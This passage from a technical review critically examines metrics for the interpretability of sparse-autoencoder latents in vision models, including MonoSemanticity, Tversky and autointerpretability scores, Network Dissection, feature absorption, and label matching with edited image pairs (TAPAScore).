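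The majority agreed with MS 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement rose from 56.6 percent for pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100 percent for pairs that differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The 82.8 percent figure is calculated as if all differences up to 0.9 were equally common. Counting every question equally gives about 81 percent.

The scores for an expansion factor of 4 have a standard deviation of 0.19, so two latents picked at random will typically differ by about 0.2. People agreed with MS on 66 to 71 percent of pairs about that far apart. The score is good for separating very uniform latents from very mixed ones, but it is a rough guide to which of two ordinary latents is more uniform.

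The question was also about similarity, so nobody had to name what the images shared or predict whether a new image would activate the latent, as GPT-4o did in Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal's test. A grid of dim, blurry photographs might look very alike without suggesting a name for the latent.

Another limitation is that people saw only the top 16 images, while MS covers the whole range of activation. The latent in the earlier example fires on 90 koala photographs and more weakly on 400 photographs of other grey, furry animals. If the weaker activations are 0.3 times as strong, pairs of koalas carry only 18 percent of the total weight. The other animals largely determine the score, even though none would appear in the grid. Including weak activations is an advantage of MS over a catalogue, but the human study didn't test whether people would find the weakly activating images alike.

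### Good latents with low scores

MS can also be low for a latent that represents exactly one thing. Suppose a Brazil latent fires equally on four kinds of picture: flags, football shirts, beaches and carnival costumes. Let two pictures of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8 and two of different kinds 0.01, which is about the average for ImageNet under DINOv2. With many pictures of each kind, a quarter of the pairs match, and the score is

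0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.01 ≈ 0.21.

A latent that fires equally on koalas and car fronts would score about 0.41 under the same assumptions, because half of its pairs match. MS would therefore rank this polysemantic latent well above a correct latent for Brazil. A latent for dusk that fires on beaches, streets and mountains would have the same problem as the Brazil latent. Four latents, one for each kind of Brazilian picture, would score 0.8 each, so ranking dictionaries by MS favours those that split broad concepts into narrow ones.

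In an experiment with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, researchers trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with five nested levels, whose sizes matched the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. Average MS was 0.06 for the first level, where the latents should be the most general, and rose at every step, to 0.24 for the last. The top images for the last level also came from more closely related species than those for any other level. The early latents may score low because they are broad, but they may also simply be worse, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

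A high score can't show whether a latent responds to koalas or to the eucalyptus trees they sit in. MS has also failed to separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones, so a high average score doesn't establish that an autoencoder learned anything from training.

### The choice of scoring encoder

The same CLIP neurons score 0.01 on average when DINOv2 is the scoring encoder and 0.48 when a Base-size CLIP is. The scores are higher with CLIP because its image vectors point in broadly similar directions, which gives any two images a fairly high cosine similarity.

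*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) compared three encoders on 100 ImageNet classes. The average similarity between images was 0.07 for a small convolutional version of DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2, which processes images and text, and 0.52 for CLIP. The MS of the latents followed the same order, whichever model the autoencoder had been trained on. MS values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same scoring encoder.

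Measuring how far a score has moved from its baseline towards 1 fixes part of this problem. The autoencoder with an expansion factor of 4 averages 0.23 with DINOv2, where the baseline is 0.01, and 0.62 with CLIP, where the baseline is 0.48. These averages are 22 and 27 percent of the way from baseline to 1, which is a much smaller difference than between the raw scores.

Subtracting a baseline can't remove differences between encoders in which images count as alike. In Liu and colleagues' work, CLIP put more weight on the type of object and DINO on colours and style, so a latent for a type of object could rank higher with CLIP and a latent for a style higher with DINO. People in the human study agreed about equally often with scores from DINOv2 and CLIP, so the study doesn't show which encoder to use.

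Filus and Pokuciński propose doing without the scoring encoder. Their Tversky score compares images by which latents they activate. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average in the training data. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates those for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three of the five latents, so their similarity is 0.6. A latent's Tversky score is the average similarity of up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active.

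For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the correlation between this score and MS across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński reasonably attribute the weaker agreement to CLIP's geometry, but low agreement doesn't show which score is right.

The Tversky score also has a weakness, because it depends on the rest of the dictionary. Latents with nearly parallel encoder directions, like the thousands in Fry's dictionary, will tend to fire on the same images, which makes the images look similar and gives all of these latents a high score. Filus and Pokuciński suggest detecting such cases by measuring how much the original model's vectors vary among the images that activate a latent. This check uses an encoder again, but needs none beyond the original model.

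They also tested whether either score predicts how much classification accuracy depends on individual latents. This matters in practice because the researchers who introduced MS recommend it for choosing latents to steer the chatbot LLaVA. For each autoencoder, Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear classifier to recognise the 100 classes from the latents. They then set the latents with the largest weights for a class to zero and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. The table gives the correlation between this fall and the average score, across 18 autoencoders for each model.

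| Model | 1 latent removed: MS | 1 latent removed: Tversky | 32 removed: MS | 32 removed: Tversky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| CLIP | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| BLIP2 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

MS does slightly better for DINOv3, and the Tversky score does better for CLIP, most clearly when four latents are removed (a correlation of 0.86, against 0.65 for MS). With 32 latents removed, neither score's correlation for CLIP is statistically significant. The results for BLIP2 are mixed. The Tversky score therefore seems most useful where the encoder's geometry distorts MS, as its inventors intended.

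However, the number of active latents may explain much of the correlation. The autoencoders had 10, 32 or 64 active latents per image, and the sparsest ones tended to have both the highest scores and the largest falls in accuracy. Removing one of 10 active latents does more damage than removing one of 64. The test also compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show that a high-scoring latent matters more than a low-scoring one in the same autoencoder. And because the classifier isn't part of CLIP, even a large fall in accuracy doesn't show that CLIP itself uses the latent.

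### Training for higher scores

Once MS took little computation, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues could add a term based on it to the training loss. The term, MonoLoss, is 1 minus the average MS of the latents on the current batch of images. It is multiplied by a constant that sets its strength. Adding it made each pass through the data take about 4 percent longer.

MonoLoss raised the average MS in nearly every combination of encoder, dataset and autoencoder. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Open Images, a collection of everyday photographs, the average rose from 0.361 to 0.514 for CLIP, while the variance explained fell only from 78.6 to 78.1 percent. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the average rose more, from 0.137 to 0.424, but the variance explained also fell more, from 67.8 to 64.5 percent.

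A higher MS is weak evidence of better latents when training directly optimises it. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues therefore also measured class purity, the share of the images activating a latent that belong to its most common class. Purity rose for every combination of encoder and autoencoder, in one case from 0.152 to 0.723. This is better evidence because purity is based on human labels rather than on similarity computed by a model. But purity, like MS, tends to be higher for narrow latents. For example, a latent that correctly grouped French football kits and fighter jets could score higher on both measures if it stopped activating on the jets.

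One of their examples does look like a real improvement. Without MonoLoss, a latent fired most strongly on polar bears and ice, and more weakly on images that included sport and food. With MonoLoss, the latent in the same position fired mostly on bears at all activation strengths. A catalogue of top images would have shown polar bears in both cases.

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) raised the scores of TopK autoencoders without training on MS. A latent that just misses the cut for the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training does little to make it clearly active or clearly silent. One of their penalties pushes the pre-cut values of unselected latents towards zero.

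Their other penalty divides the sum of the latent values by the square root of the sum of their squares. Two latents with values of 3 and 4 give 7/5 = 1.4, while one latent with a value of 5 gives 5/5 = 1. Shrinking every value by the same factor lowers the L1 penalty but leaves this ratio unchanged.

The table shows average MS on ImageNet for k = 32, with 8,192 latents.

| Encoder | No added penalty | Penalty on unselected values | Ratio penalty |
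|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

Reconstruction was about as good as before or slightly better. The gains for CLIP and SigLIP 2 are small, and Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on MS. They also scored latents with the same encoder they used to train the autoencoder. This makes the score partly circular, since images that strongly activate the same latent share a component of their vectors in that encoder. This circularity doesn't invalidate comparisons between penalties, but scores from an independent encoder would be more convincing.

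Both penalties apply only to latents selected for at least one image in the batch. Without this restriction, nothing counteracts the penalty on latents that are never selected, and many stop firing. For CLIP on Open Images with k = 32, the number of dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514 when the researchers applied the penalty on unselected values to every latent.

The ratio penalty raised MS less, but it concentrated more of the information in the strongest latents. A classifier restricted to the few most active latents on each image therefore became more accurate, which should also help a person who can read only the first few. The penalty on unselected values raised class purity more, from 0.244 to 0.384 for the vision transformer trained on labels. That was the highest purity in any of the paper's comparisons that counted all activations equally, but on average more than 60 percent of the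 images activating a latent were still outside its most common class. Some of those latents may still be good, since a latent for dogs in general would have very low purity in a dataset with 118 classes of dog.

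## Describing a latent in words and testing the description

A latent's MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate it are, but doesn't identify what they have in common. Someone who wants to find the latent for dusk, or switch off the one for watermarks, also needs to know what each latent represents. Researchers usually name latents automatically, either by comparing a latent's direction with words in CLIP's shared space for images and text, or by showing a language model the images that activate the latent most strongly.

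### Names from CLIP's text encoder

If an autoencoder works on CLIP's final image vectors, its dictionary directions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so a researcher can look up the word closest to each direction. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues did this in *Discover-then-Name* (2024) for 8,192 latents from a convolutional version of CLIP. They computed text vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave each latent the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the latent's direction.

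A latent's name depends heavily on the list of candidate words. Two latents were both named "bridge" at first. When Rao and colleagues added longer phrases to the list, one became "arch bridge" and the other "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge", the names changed to "Prague" and "Lisbon", cities that each have a prominent bridge of the matching type.

The lookup also returns a word for every latent, even if there is nothing to name. To see how often the names fit, Rao and colleagues showed 22 people the top 12 images for each of 15 latents and 9 original neurons. Participants rated whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it. The latents generally scored higher than the neurons on both. Latents whose directions were close to their word also had more consistent images than latents far from any word, so a low similarity is a useful warning.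 But the study included only five latents at each of three levels of similarity, and the neurons' names came from a different method.

The researchers also used the names to choose which latents a classifier should rely on. They trained the classifier on photographs that always showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, with five latents for each class, then sorted the ten latents by name alone. Half had names such as "sparrow" and "gull", and the rest included "forest", "beach" and the unhelpful "clic". Keeping only the bird latents raised accuracy on landbirds over water from 71.3 to 86.6 percent, and on waterbirds over land from 57.5 to 71.3 percent. Removing them instead lowered both to under 29 percent. This is good evidence that the names separate bird latents from background latents, though it doesn't show that the "sparrow" latent responds more strongly to sparrows than to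 other small birds.

Fry tried a similar lookup with ImageNet's class labels, and it did not work at all, although he spent less than a day on it. Any of three problems could explain the failure. His activations came from a late layer instead of CLIP's output, and the processing after that layer may change what a direction means. ImageNet's labels also contain no words for France or the 1950s, and most of his latents fired more or less at random. The choice of layer is a general limit on the method. The method also has no obvious equivalent for DINOv2, because that model has no text encoder.

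### Descriptions from images

A language model that accepts images can describe latents from any vision model. Daujotas gave Gemini some of the images that most activated each latent, along with a standard picture before and after he strengthened the latent in it. A reviewer rated 63 percent of 200 randomly chosen labels as good or great, which is more informative than a set of hand-picked examples. But the rating is one person's opinion of whether a label fits, and it doesn't show what else activates the latent. Daujotas suggested a stricter test, in which a language model predicts from the label which images will activate the latent.

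*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test. A language model is given the images that a description was based on and has to pick that description out of five. The other four describe random latents. This test can catch a description that doesn't fit the images at all, but it can miss one that is too broad. For example, "chest scan" could be chosen over four descriptions of other body parts even if the latent responds to one particular abnormality.

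Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, tested whether a description picks out the right part of an image. Their autoencoder had 131,072 latents and worked on layer 25 of the chatbot LLaVA-NeXT, which is in its language model rather than its vision encoder. They gave a larger chatbot the five images that activated each latent most strongly, with everything except the most active patches blacked out, and had it describe what the images shared. Other software outlined whatever matched the description. The researchers then calculated intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the outline and the latent's active region overlapped, divided by the total area the two covered.

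The average IoU for 5,000 latents was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random images. IoU was highest for materials (0.39) and lowest for colours (0.10). The random-image baseline is very easy to beat because a latent is usually inactive on a random image, so there is no active region to overlap with. A better control would keep the top images but use another latent's description.

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether descriptions were consistent with the active regions, and it accepted 89 percent of 600 descriptions. Human experts accepted 75 percent of a sample of 60. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that a language model may be too lenient when judging another model's descriptions.

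Top images can also mislead the model that describes a latent. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent that was active on branches with small berries. A chatbot given the top images described the latent as a bird perched on a branch.

Their alternative uses no example images. They give a chatbot a blank white picture, add the latent's direction to the activations of its vision encoder, and ask what it sees. For the branch latent, the chatbot described thin, intertwining branches with berries.

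One test of this problem in the chatbot InternVL3 used the 300 latents for which the blank-image description most outperformed the top-image description in IoU. When the top images had their active regions highlighted, 125 of the descriptions named an animal where the blank-image method had described a background. Blacking out the inactive regions reduced this to 19. The choice of latents puts top images at a disadvantage, but the comparison shows that most of these errors came from the inactive regions.

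Ferrando and colleagues then used an image generator to make images from each description and measured how strongly those images activated the latent. For the chatbot Gemma 3, the table shows how often a generated image activated the latent more than a random photograph did. The chance level is 50 percent.

| Source of the description | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Blank image with the latent added | 68% |
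| Top images, inactive regions blacked out | 72% |
| Top images, active regions highlighted | 79% |
| Highlighted top images with the latent added | 84% |

Blacking out the surroundings therefore removes context that often helps to identify the active region. The blank-image method was the least accurate, and it may not work everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on 100 object latents in LLaVA-NeXT, the chatbot's answer changed for only 11. Descriptions from the blank image are still a useful check, because top-image descriptions that agreed with them tended to do better in the drawing test.

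Written descriptions also make a dictionary searchable. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* had identified depth and perspective features as specialities of DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues searched their own dictionary for both and found apparent examples in Gemma 3's vision encoder, a version of SigLIP. They call this finding anecdotal, but it casts some doubt on whether these features are specific to DINOv2.

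Even a good description leaves out some of what the images show. Gu and colleagues repeated their test with pairs of similar images, giving the language model only a written description of the latent. It picked the more strongly activating image 71 to 74 percent of the time on ImageNet, and 59 to 63 percent on birds and cars. Showing the model the latent's top images instead gave better results in all eight comparisons, although the same model had written the descriptions from top images. Using descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on ImageNet but almost 6 on cars for one encoder, presumably because small differences in shape or pattern are hard to put into words.

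### Predicting activations from a description

The autointerpretability score (AIS) requires predicting how active the latent is in each part of an image. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it from research on language models, where the description is based on words and their activations. They added captions because images have no words.

1. They divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and a captioning model describes each of the 16 squares.
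2. For one latent, a language model reads the captions for five of its top ten images, together with the latent's activation on each square, from 0 to 10. It writes a one-sentence description of what activates the latent.
3. A language model then receives this description and the captions for ten other images, without their activations. Five are the rest of the top ten and five are random. It predicts the activation on all 160 squares.
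4. The AIS is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

One latent received a description about green vegetation and an AIS of 0.76. On the first five squares, its true activations were 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5, and the predicted activations were 9, 8, 4, 9 and 9. Correlation ignores this difference in scale, so a description only has to separate strong activations from weak ones. The random images make this easier, because a vague description might be enough to tell them from the top images. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, used pairs that were similar by design.

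Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of three kinds of autoencoder, three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled images) and three datasets. Each autoencoder had 12,288 latents and worked on patch tokens. The table gives the range of average scores over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset.

| Autoencoder | Latents active per patch | Average AIS | Average MS |
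|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.106 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.002 to 0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.0004 to 0.015 |

The first two kinds of autoencoder aren't really sparse. The ReLU autoencoders use half of their 12,288 latents, or about 6,000, for one patch, while the matching pursuit ones use about 100. The low scores for TopK therefore don't show that a TopK autoencoder with 20 or 30 active latents would do badly.

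Each average covers only the 200 latents with the highest average activation among those that fired on more than 320 squares. This excludes any latent for something that appears in 20 images or fewer. The scores therefore apply mostly to common, strongly active latents, and much less to the rare, specific ones that fill catalogues.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions between squares for one configuration, a ReLU autoencoder for DINOv2 on bird photographs. The average AIS fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the procedure doesn't produce positive scores without informative captions. This control doesn't test whether the descriptions are specific to their latents, which the researchers could have tested by making predictions from another latent's description.

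The captions may limit the scores more than the language model does. In the same configuration, AIS rose from 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter language model to 0.33 with a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, but stayed at 0.33 with the family's 26-billion-parameter model. The captioner was told to describe texture, shapes and colours. Its captions do mention objects such as birds, leaves and water, but a caption about the texture and colour of one square would rarely mention someone's role, the relationship between two people or the country in a photograph. A latent for any of these could get a low AIS simply because the language model never received the relevant information. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions discard visual information and point out that newer models could do the task directly from the images.

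They also compared the language model with people. Participants saw images and activations for two latents, one for branches and one for water, then predicted activations on ten new images for each. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their descriptions were missing or too vague, and six of the 20 images because the latent was inactive on them. On the remaining 14 images, the language model's AIS correlated with that of the remaining 16 people at 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

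The language model tends to do well on the same images that people do well on, but the interval ranges from a very weak relationship to a very strong one. Branches and water are also easy to recognise from texture and colour. The study doesn't show whether AIS would match human judgement for a latent about people or events.

### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of interpretability don't correlate with one another or with AIS, so no single one is enough. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, though the conclusion may be right.

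The correlations are across 27 configurations, with each score averaged within a configuration. Two scores can rank the latents in each dictionary identically and still rank the dictionaries differently by their averages. Suppose dictionary A has three latents with MS values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and AIS values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, while dictionary B has three latents with values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on both scores. MS and AIS put the latents in the same order within each dictionary, but B has the higher average MS (0.4 against 0.2) and the lower average AIS (0.4 against 0.6). Someone choosing between latents in one dictionary needs to know whether the scores agree on those latents, which the averages can't show.

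The very low MS values probably also reflect the formula. Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight, which penalises latents for being inactive. In all nine combinations of encoder and dataset, the ReLU autoencoder has the highest MS and the matching pursuit autoencoder the lowest, which matches their order by number of active latents. In the work that introduced MS, sparser codes scored higher. Chiaburu and colleagues compare their values with that work's range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 and point out that their own autoencoders use patch tokens. This may also affect the values, but the two sets of numbers aren't on the same scale.

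The divisor could also explain an odd result for DINOv2's original neurons. On bird photographs, the neurons had a higher MS than the latents at all four layers tested, but a lower AIS. A neuron's rescaled values are rarely near zero, so almost every pair of images adds something to its score, while most pairs add nothing to a sparse latent's score. The AIS comparison is also less reliable in the early layers. At layer 2, the researchers had to discard 181 of the 200 neurons because both the predicted and true activations were zero. The comparison is fairer at the final layer, where they discarded only two neurons and the average AIS was 0.35 for latents and 0.28 for neurons.

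Some of the other measures had little chance of correlating with anything because their values often repeat across configurations. Connectivity, the share of latent pairs that are ever active on the same image, is 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 configurations. Coherence, the highest cosine similarity between any two dictionary directions, is 0.2111 in all six ReLU dictionaries for SigLIP and the label-trained transformer, across three datasets.

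Dictionaries that had learned from such different data should not match to four decimal places. One would also expect a value of about 0.2 from 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions. Most likely, these dictionaries stayed close to their random starting values and only the encoder learned much. Even so, their average AIS was between 0.15 and 0.35, and it was always higher than the TopK autoencoder's for the same encoder and dataset. If this explanation is right, a moderate AIS is possible even when training has barely changed the dictionary directions.

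Recalculating MS as a weighted average would show how much of its disagreement with AIS comes from the divisor. The sparsest autoencoders, which have the highest AIS in six of the nine combinations, might then also have the highest MS. It would be more useful to compare the two scores for individual latents, using descriptions based on the images themselves.

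## Comparing latents with labelled images and edited image pairs

MS and AIS both rely on a second model. Human labels allow a more direct test. If annotators have marked every image that contains an umbrella, a researcher can check whether a latent is active on those images and inactive on the rest of the collection.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to the neurons of convolutional image classifiers, several years before Fry's catalogue. They merged existing datasets into a collection called Broden, which has annotators' outlines of objects, parts and materials, as well as labels for scenes, textures and eleven colours. Each neuron in these networks produces a map of activations over the image, so the researchers could compare where it fires with where each label applies.

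1. For each neuron, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the collection.
2. They enlarge the neuron's maps to the size of the images and mark the regions above that level.
3. For each of 1,197 labels, they calculate the IoU between the marked regions and the labelled ones over the whole collection.
4. If the best IoU is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for that label.

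An IoU of 0.04 is a better score than it looks because the fixed 0.5 percent limits how high the score can go. If red covers 9 percent of all pixels, a neuron that marks only red pixels can reach an IoU of at most about 0.06 (0.5 divided by 9). The score therefore depends partly on how common a label is. Changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

To check the labels, the researchers showed people 15 images for each neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. They tested only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent.

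Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect, which probably explains much of that gap. As Bau and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds perfectly to something Broden doesn't label will still get a low score. The same is true of every test that compares units with a fixed list of labels.

They also rotated the activations of the last layer at random, which preserves all the information but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. The number of labels with a detector fell by 80 percent, so the original neurons matched the labels far better than arbitrary axes did. The same may not be true in a transformer's residual stream.

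### Why one label may need several latents

Network Dissection gives each neuron its single best label. This works less well for SAEs, because an SAE can divide one labelled concept among several latents through feature splitting or absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied both problems in language models, using the first letters of words as labels.

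One SAE had a latent for words that start with a lower-case l and another for words that start with a capital L. Splits like this do little harm once noticed, since the two latents together still cover the letter. To find them, the researchers trained a classifier on the best single latent and then on the best two. A large improvement from the second latent suggests a split.

Absorption is harder to notice. A latent for words starting with S fired on most such words but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction contained part of the direction for "starts with S". Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less likely to name the right letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" latent's direction, switching that latent off had no significant effect. So the model still had the information, but someone who looked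 only at the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "koala" as (0, 1), so that a picture of a koala has the activation (1, 1). Two separate latents would reconstruct it with a value of 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ. If the koala latent points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a value of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. The animal latent must then be inactive on koalas.

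Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which one property was present 25 percent of the time and another 5 percent, always together with the first. The SAE learned the arrangement with the lower training loss, so the general latent missed a fifth of its cases. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered both perfectly.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. It lowers a latent's recall (the share of labelled cases it activates on) but need not affect its precision (the share of its activations that are correct). First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

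Absorption also occurs in vision. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encodings of Gemma 4, a model that processes text and images. They linked a general "parent" latent to a specific "child" when the parent usually fired whenever the child did. This rule excludes parents that don't fire on the child's images. Even among the remaining pairs, the parent's activation often did not rise and fall with the child's, and the parent tended to be weaker when the child was strongly active. The researchers call this soft absorption, and a test that records only whether a latent fires can't detect it.

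### Matching groups of latents to labels

Klotz and colleagues designed a matching test that allows for splitting. They took labels from two datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and COCO contains everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. A latent counts as on if its activation is above zero. To compare its on-off pattern with a label, they use the F1 score:

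F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For example, suppose an umbrella appears in images 1 to 4 of a collection.

| | Images it fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1, 2, 5 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 0.57 |
| Latent B | 3, 4 | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |

Together, the two latents detect every umbrella with one false alarm, though neither is a good detector alone. Testing every possible group of latents in a large dictionary would take far too long, so Klotz and colleagues build the group one latent at a time.

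1. The procedure picks the latent that best matches the label, which is B.
2. It removes the umbrella images that B covers, leaving images 1 and 2.
3. It picks the latent that best matches the remaining images, which is A.
4. It treats the group as on when at least one member is on. Adding A raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.89, so A stays. If F1 had not risen, the procedure would have stopped without adding A.

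Matching the remaining images prevents the group from filling up with duplicates. If a latent C also fired on images 3 and 4, it would have a higher F1 than A but add nothing to B. On COCO, with a Matryoshka autoencoder of 2,048 latents, the step-by-step procedure scored 0.40 with groups of up to ten latents, while taking the ten latents with the best individual scores gave 0.16.

The researchers recommend choosing each latent by F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. B has an F0.5 of 0.83. A latent that fired on images 1 to 8 would have the same F1 as B (0.67) but an F0.5 of 0.56. Precision matters more at this stage because later latents can catch images the group has missed but can't remove its false alarms.

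They also recommend a limit of three latents per label, since scores hardly improve beyond that. When they allowed up to 20 latents for a TopK autoencoder on CUB, half of the attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. They suspect that the autoencoder has not properly learned the attributes that need such large groups.

The matching score is the average F1 over all labels. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. The printed formula for the average combines the latents in a group with a logical AND, but the algorithm uses OR. A and B have no image in common, so with AND the umbrella group would never fire and its F1 would be zero. Implementations of the score should therefore follow the algorithm.

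### Editing one thing in an image

Matching a latent to a label is not enough to identify what the latent represents. In a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 latents, the four top images for the latent that best matched COCO's "sports ball" were all related to tennis. Only two clearly contained a ball, so the latent probably responds to tennis in general. If it represented the ball, removing only the ball from an image should switch it off.

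Klotz and colleagues used the image editor Flux2 to create image pairs for this test. In synCUB, each pair shows a bird before and after one attribute changes, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. The editor uses a photograph of another bird as a reference for the new attribute. In synCOCO, the editor removes every instance of one kind of object from a scene. The researchers didn't add objects, because inserting a car where a table had been, for example, would often make the scene unrealistic.

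The TAPAScore calculation uses the group of latents matched to each edited attribute. Each group has a value of 1 if it is on in an image and 0 if it is off. The change is the group's value after the edit minus its value before the edit.

TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Suppose ten edits change a bird's breast from solid to spotted. The group for "spotted" switches on in six pairs and off in one, for an average change of 0.5. The group for "solid" switches off in four and on in one, for an average of −0.3. The TAPAScore is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. A perfect score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, which has only removals, so scores on the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

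TAPAScore corrects one weakness of F1. If a label applies to half of all images, a latent that is always on gets an F1 of 0.67, as high as latent B in the umbrella example, but its TAPAScore is zero because it never changes. However, when an object is removed, TAPAScore counts a change in a group only if every latent in the group is off afterwards. If removing an umbrella turns off A but leaves B on, the group is still on, so no change is counted.

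The test is reliable only if the edits are good. For synCOCO, the researchers generated 9,000 pairs and kept 2,534, covering 79 of the 80 kinds of object. People checked every pair in the final set. They rejected 36 percent of the pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still visible.

The final synCUB set contains 2,933 of the 3,063 pairs and covers 43 attributes, but people reviewed only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged. In a later blind review, reviewers rejected 11 percent of a sample of unflagged pairs, so roughly one in ten unflagged pairs may be faulty. They also rejected 21 percent of a sample of flagged pairs, although the first review had removed only about 8 percent of the flagged pairs. The overall error rate may therefore be slightly higher than one in ten.

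An edit can also change latents that should have stayed the same. Groups matched to unedited attributes switched on or off 12 percent of the time on synCOCO and 21 percent on synCUB. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in the TAPAScore. Still, if an edit to a bird's breast switches one in five unrelated groups, the response is not very selective. Faulty edits may cause some of the switching. TopK autoencoders also have a fixed limit on active latents, so one latent must drop out when another enters. This limit is probably not the main cause, because JumpReLU autoencoders don't have it and had a similar rate (20 percent, against 18 for TopK).

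These datasets label people only with the COCO category "person". It is the most common category in synCOCO, partly because the editor can remove people more easily than many other things. The matching score gives all 80 categories equal weight, whereas the TAPAScore averages over image pairs and so gives "person" more weight. Neither score can show whether a latent represents an individual, a role or a relationship, because everyone has the same label.

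### Larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on final-layer class tokens from a Large CLIP model and a Small DINOv2 model. The dictionaries had 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 latents, and all types except JumpReLU had 32 active latents per image. The table shows how the CLIP results changed with the number of latents, using groups of up to three latents per label.

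| Autoencoder | Matching on CUB | TAPAScore on synCUB | TAPAScore on synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | best at 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls at larger sizes |
| BatchTopK | best at 512 | similar pattern to matching | falls at larger sizes |
| Matryoshka | best at 256 | similar pattern to matching | best at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | best at 4,096 | fairly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

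On COCO, matching improved with dictionary size for all four types and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Larger dictionaries therefore often matched the labels as well as smaller ones, or better, while responding worse to edits. A likely reason is that a larger dictionary contains more latents for things that accompany the labelled object. If a tennis latent fits the label "sports ball" slightly better than any ball latent, the matching procedure will choose the tennis latent.

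The matching score and TAPAScore tended to rise together across autoencoders on the bird data. But on the COCO data, their correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents, so a good matching score is a poor substitute for testing with edited images.

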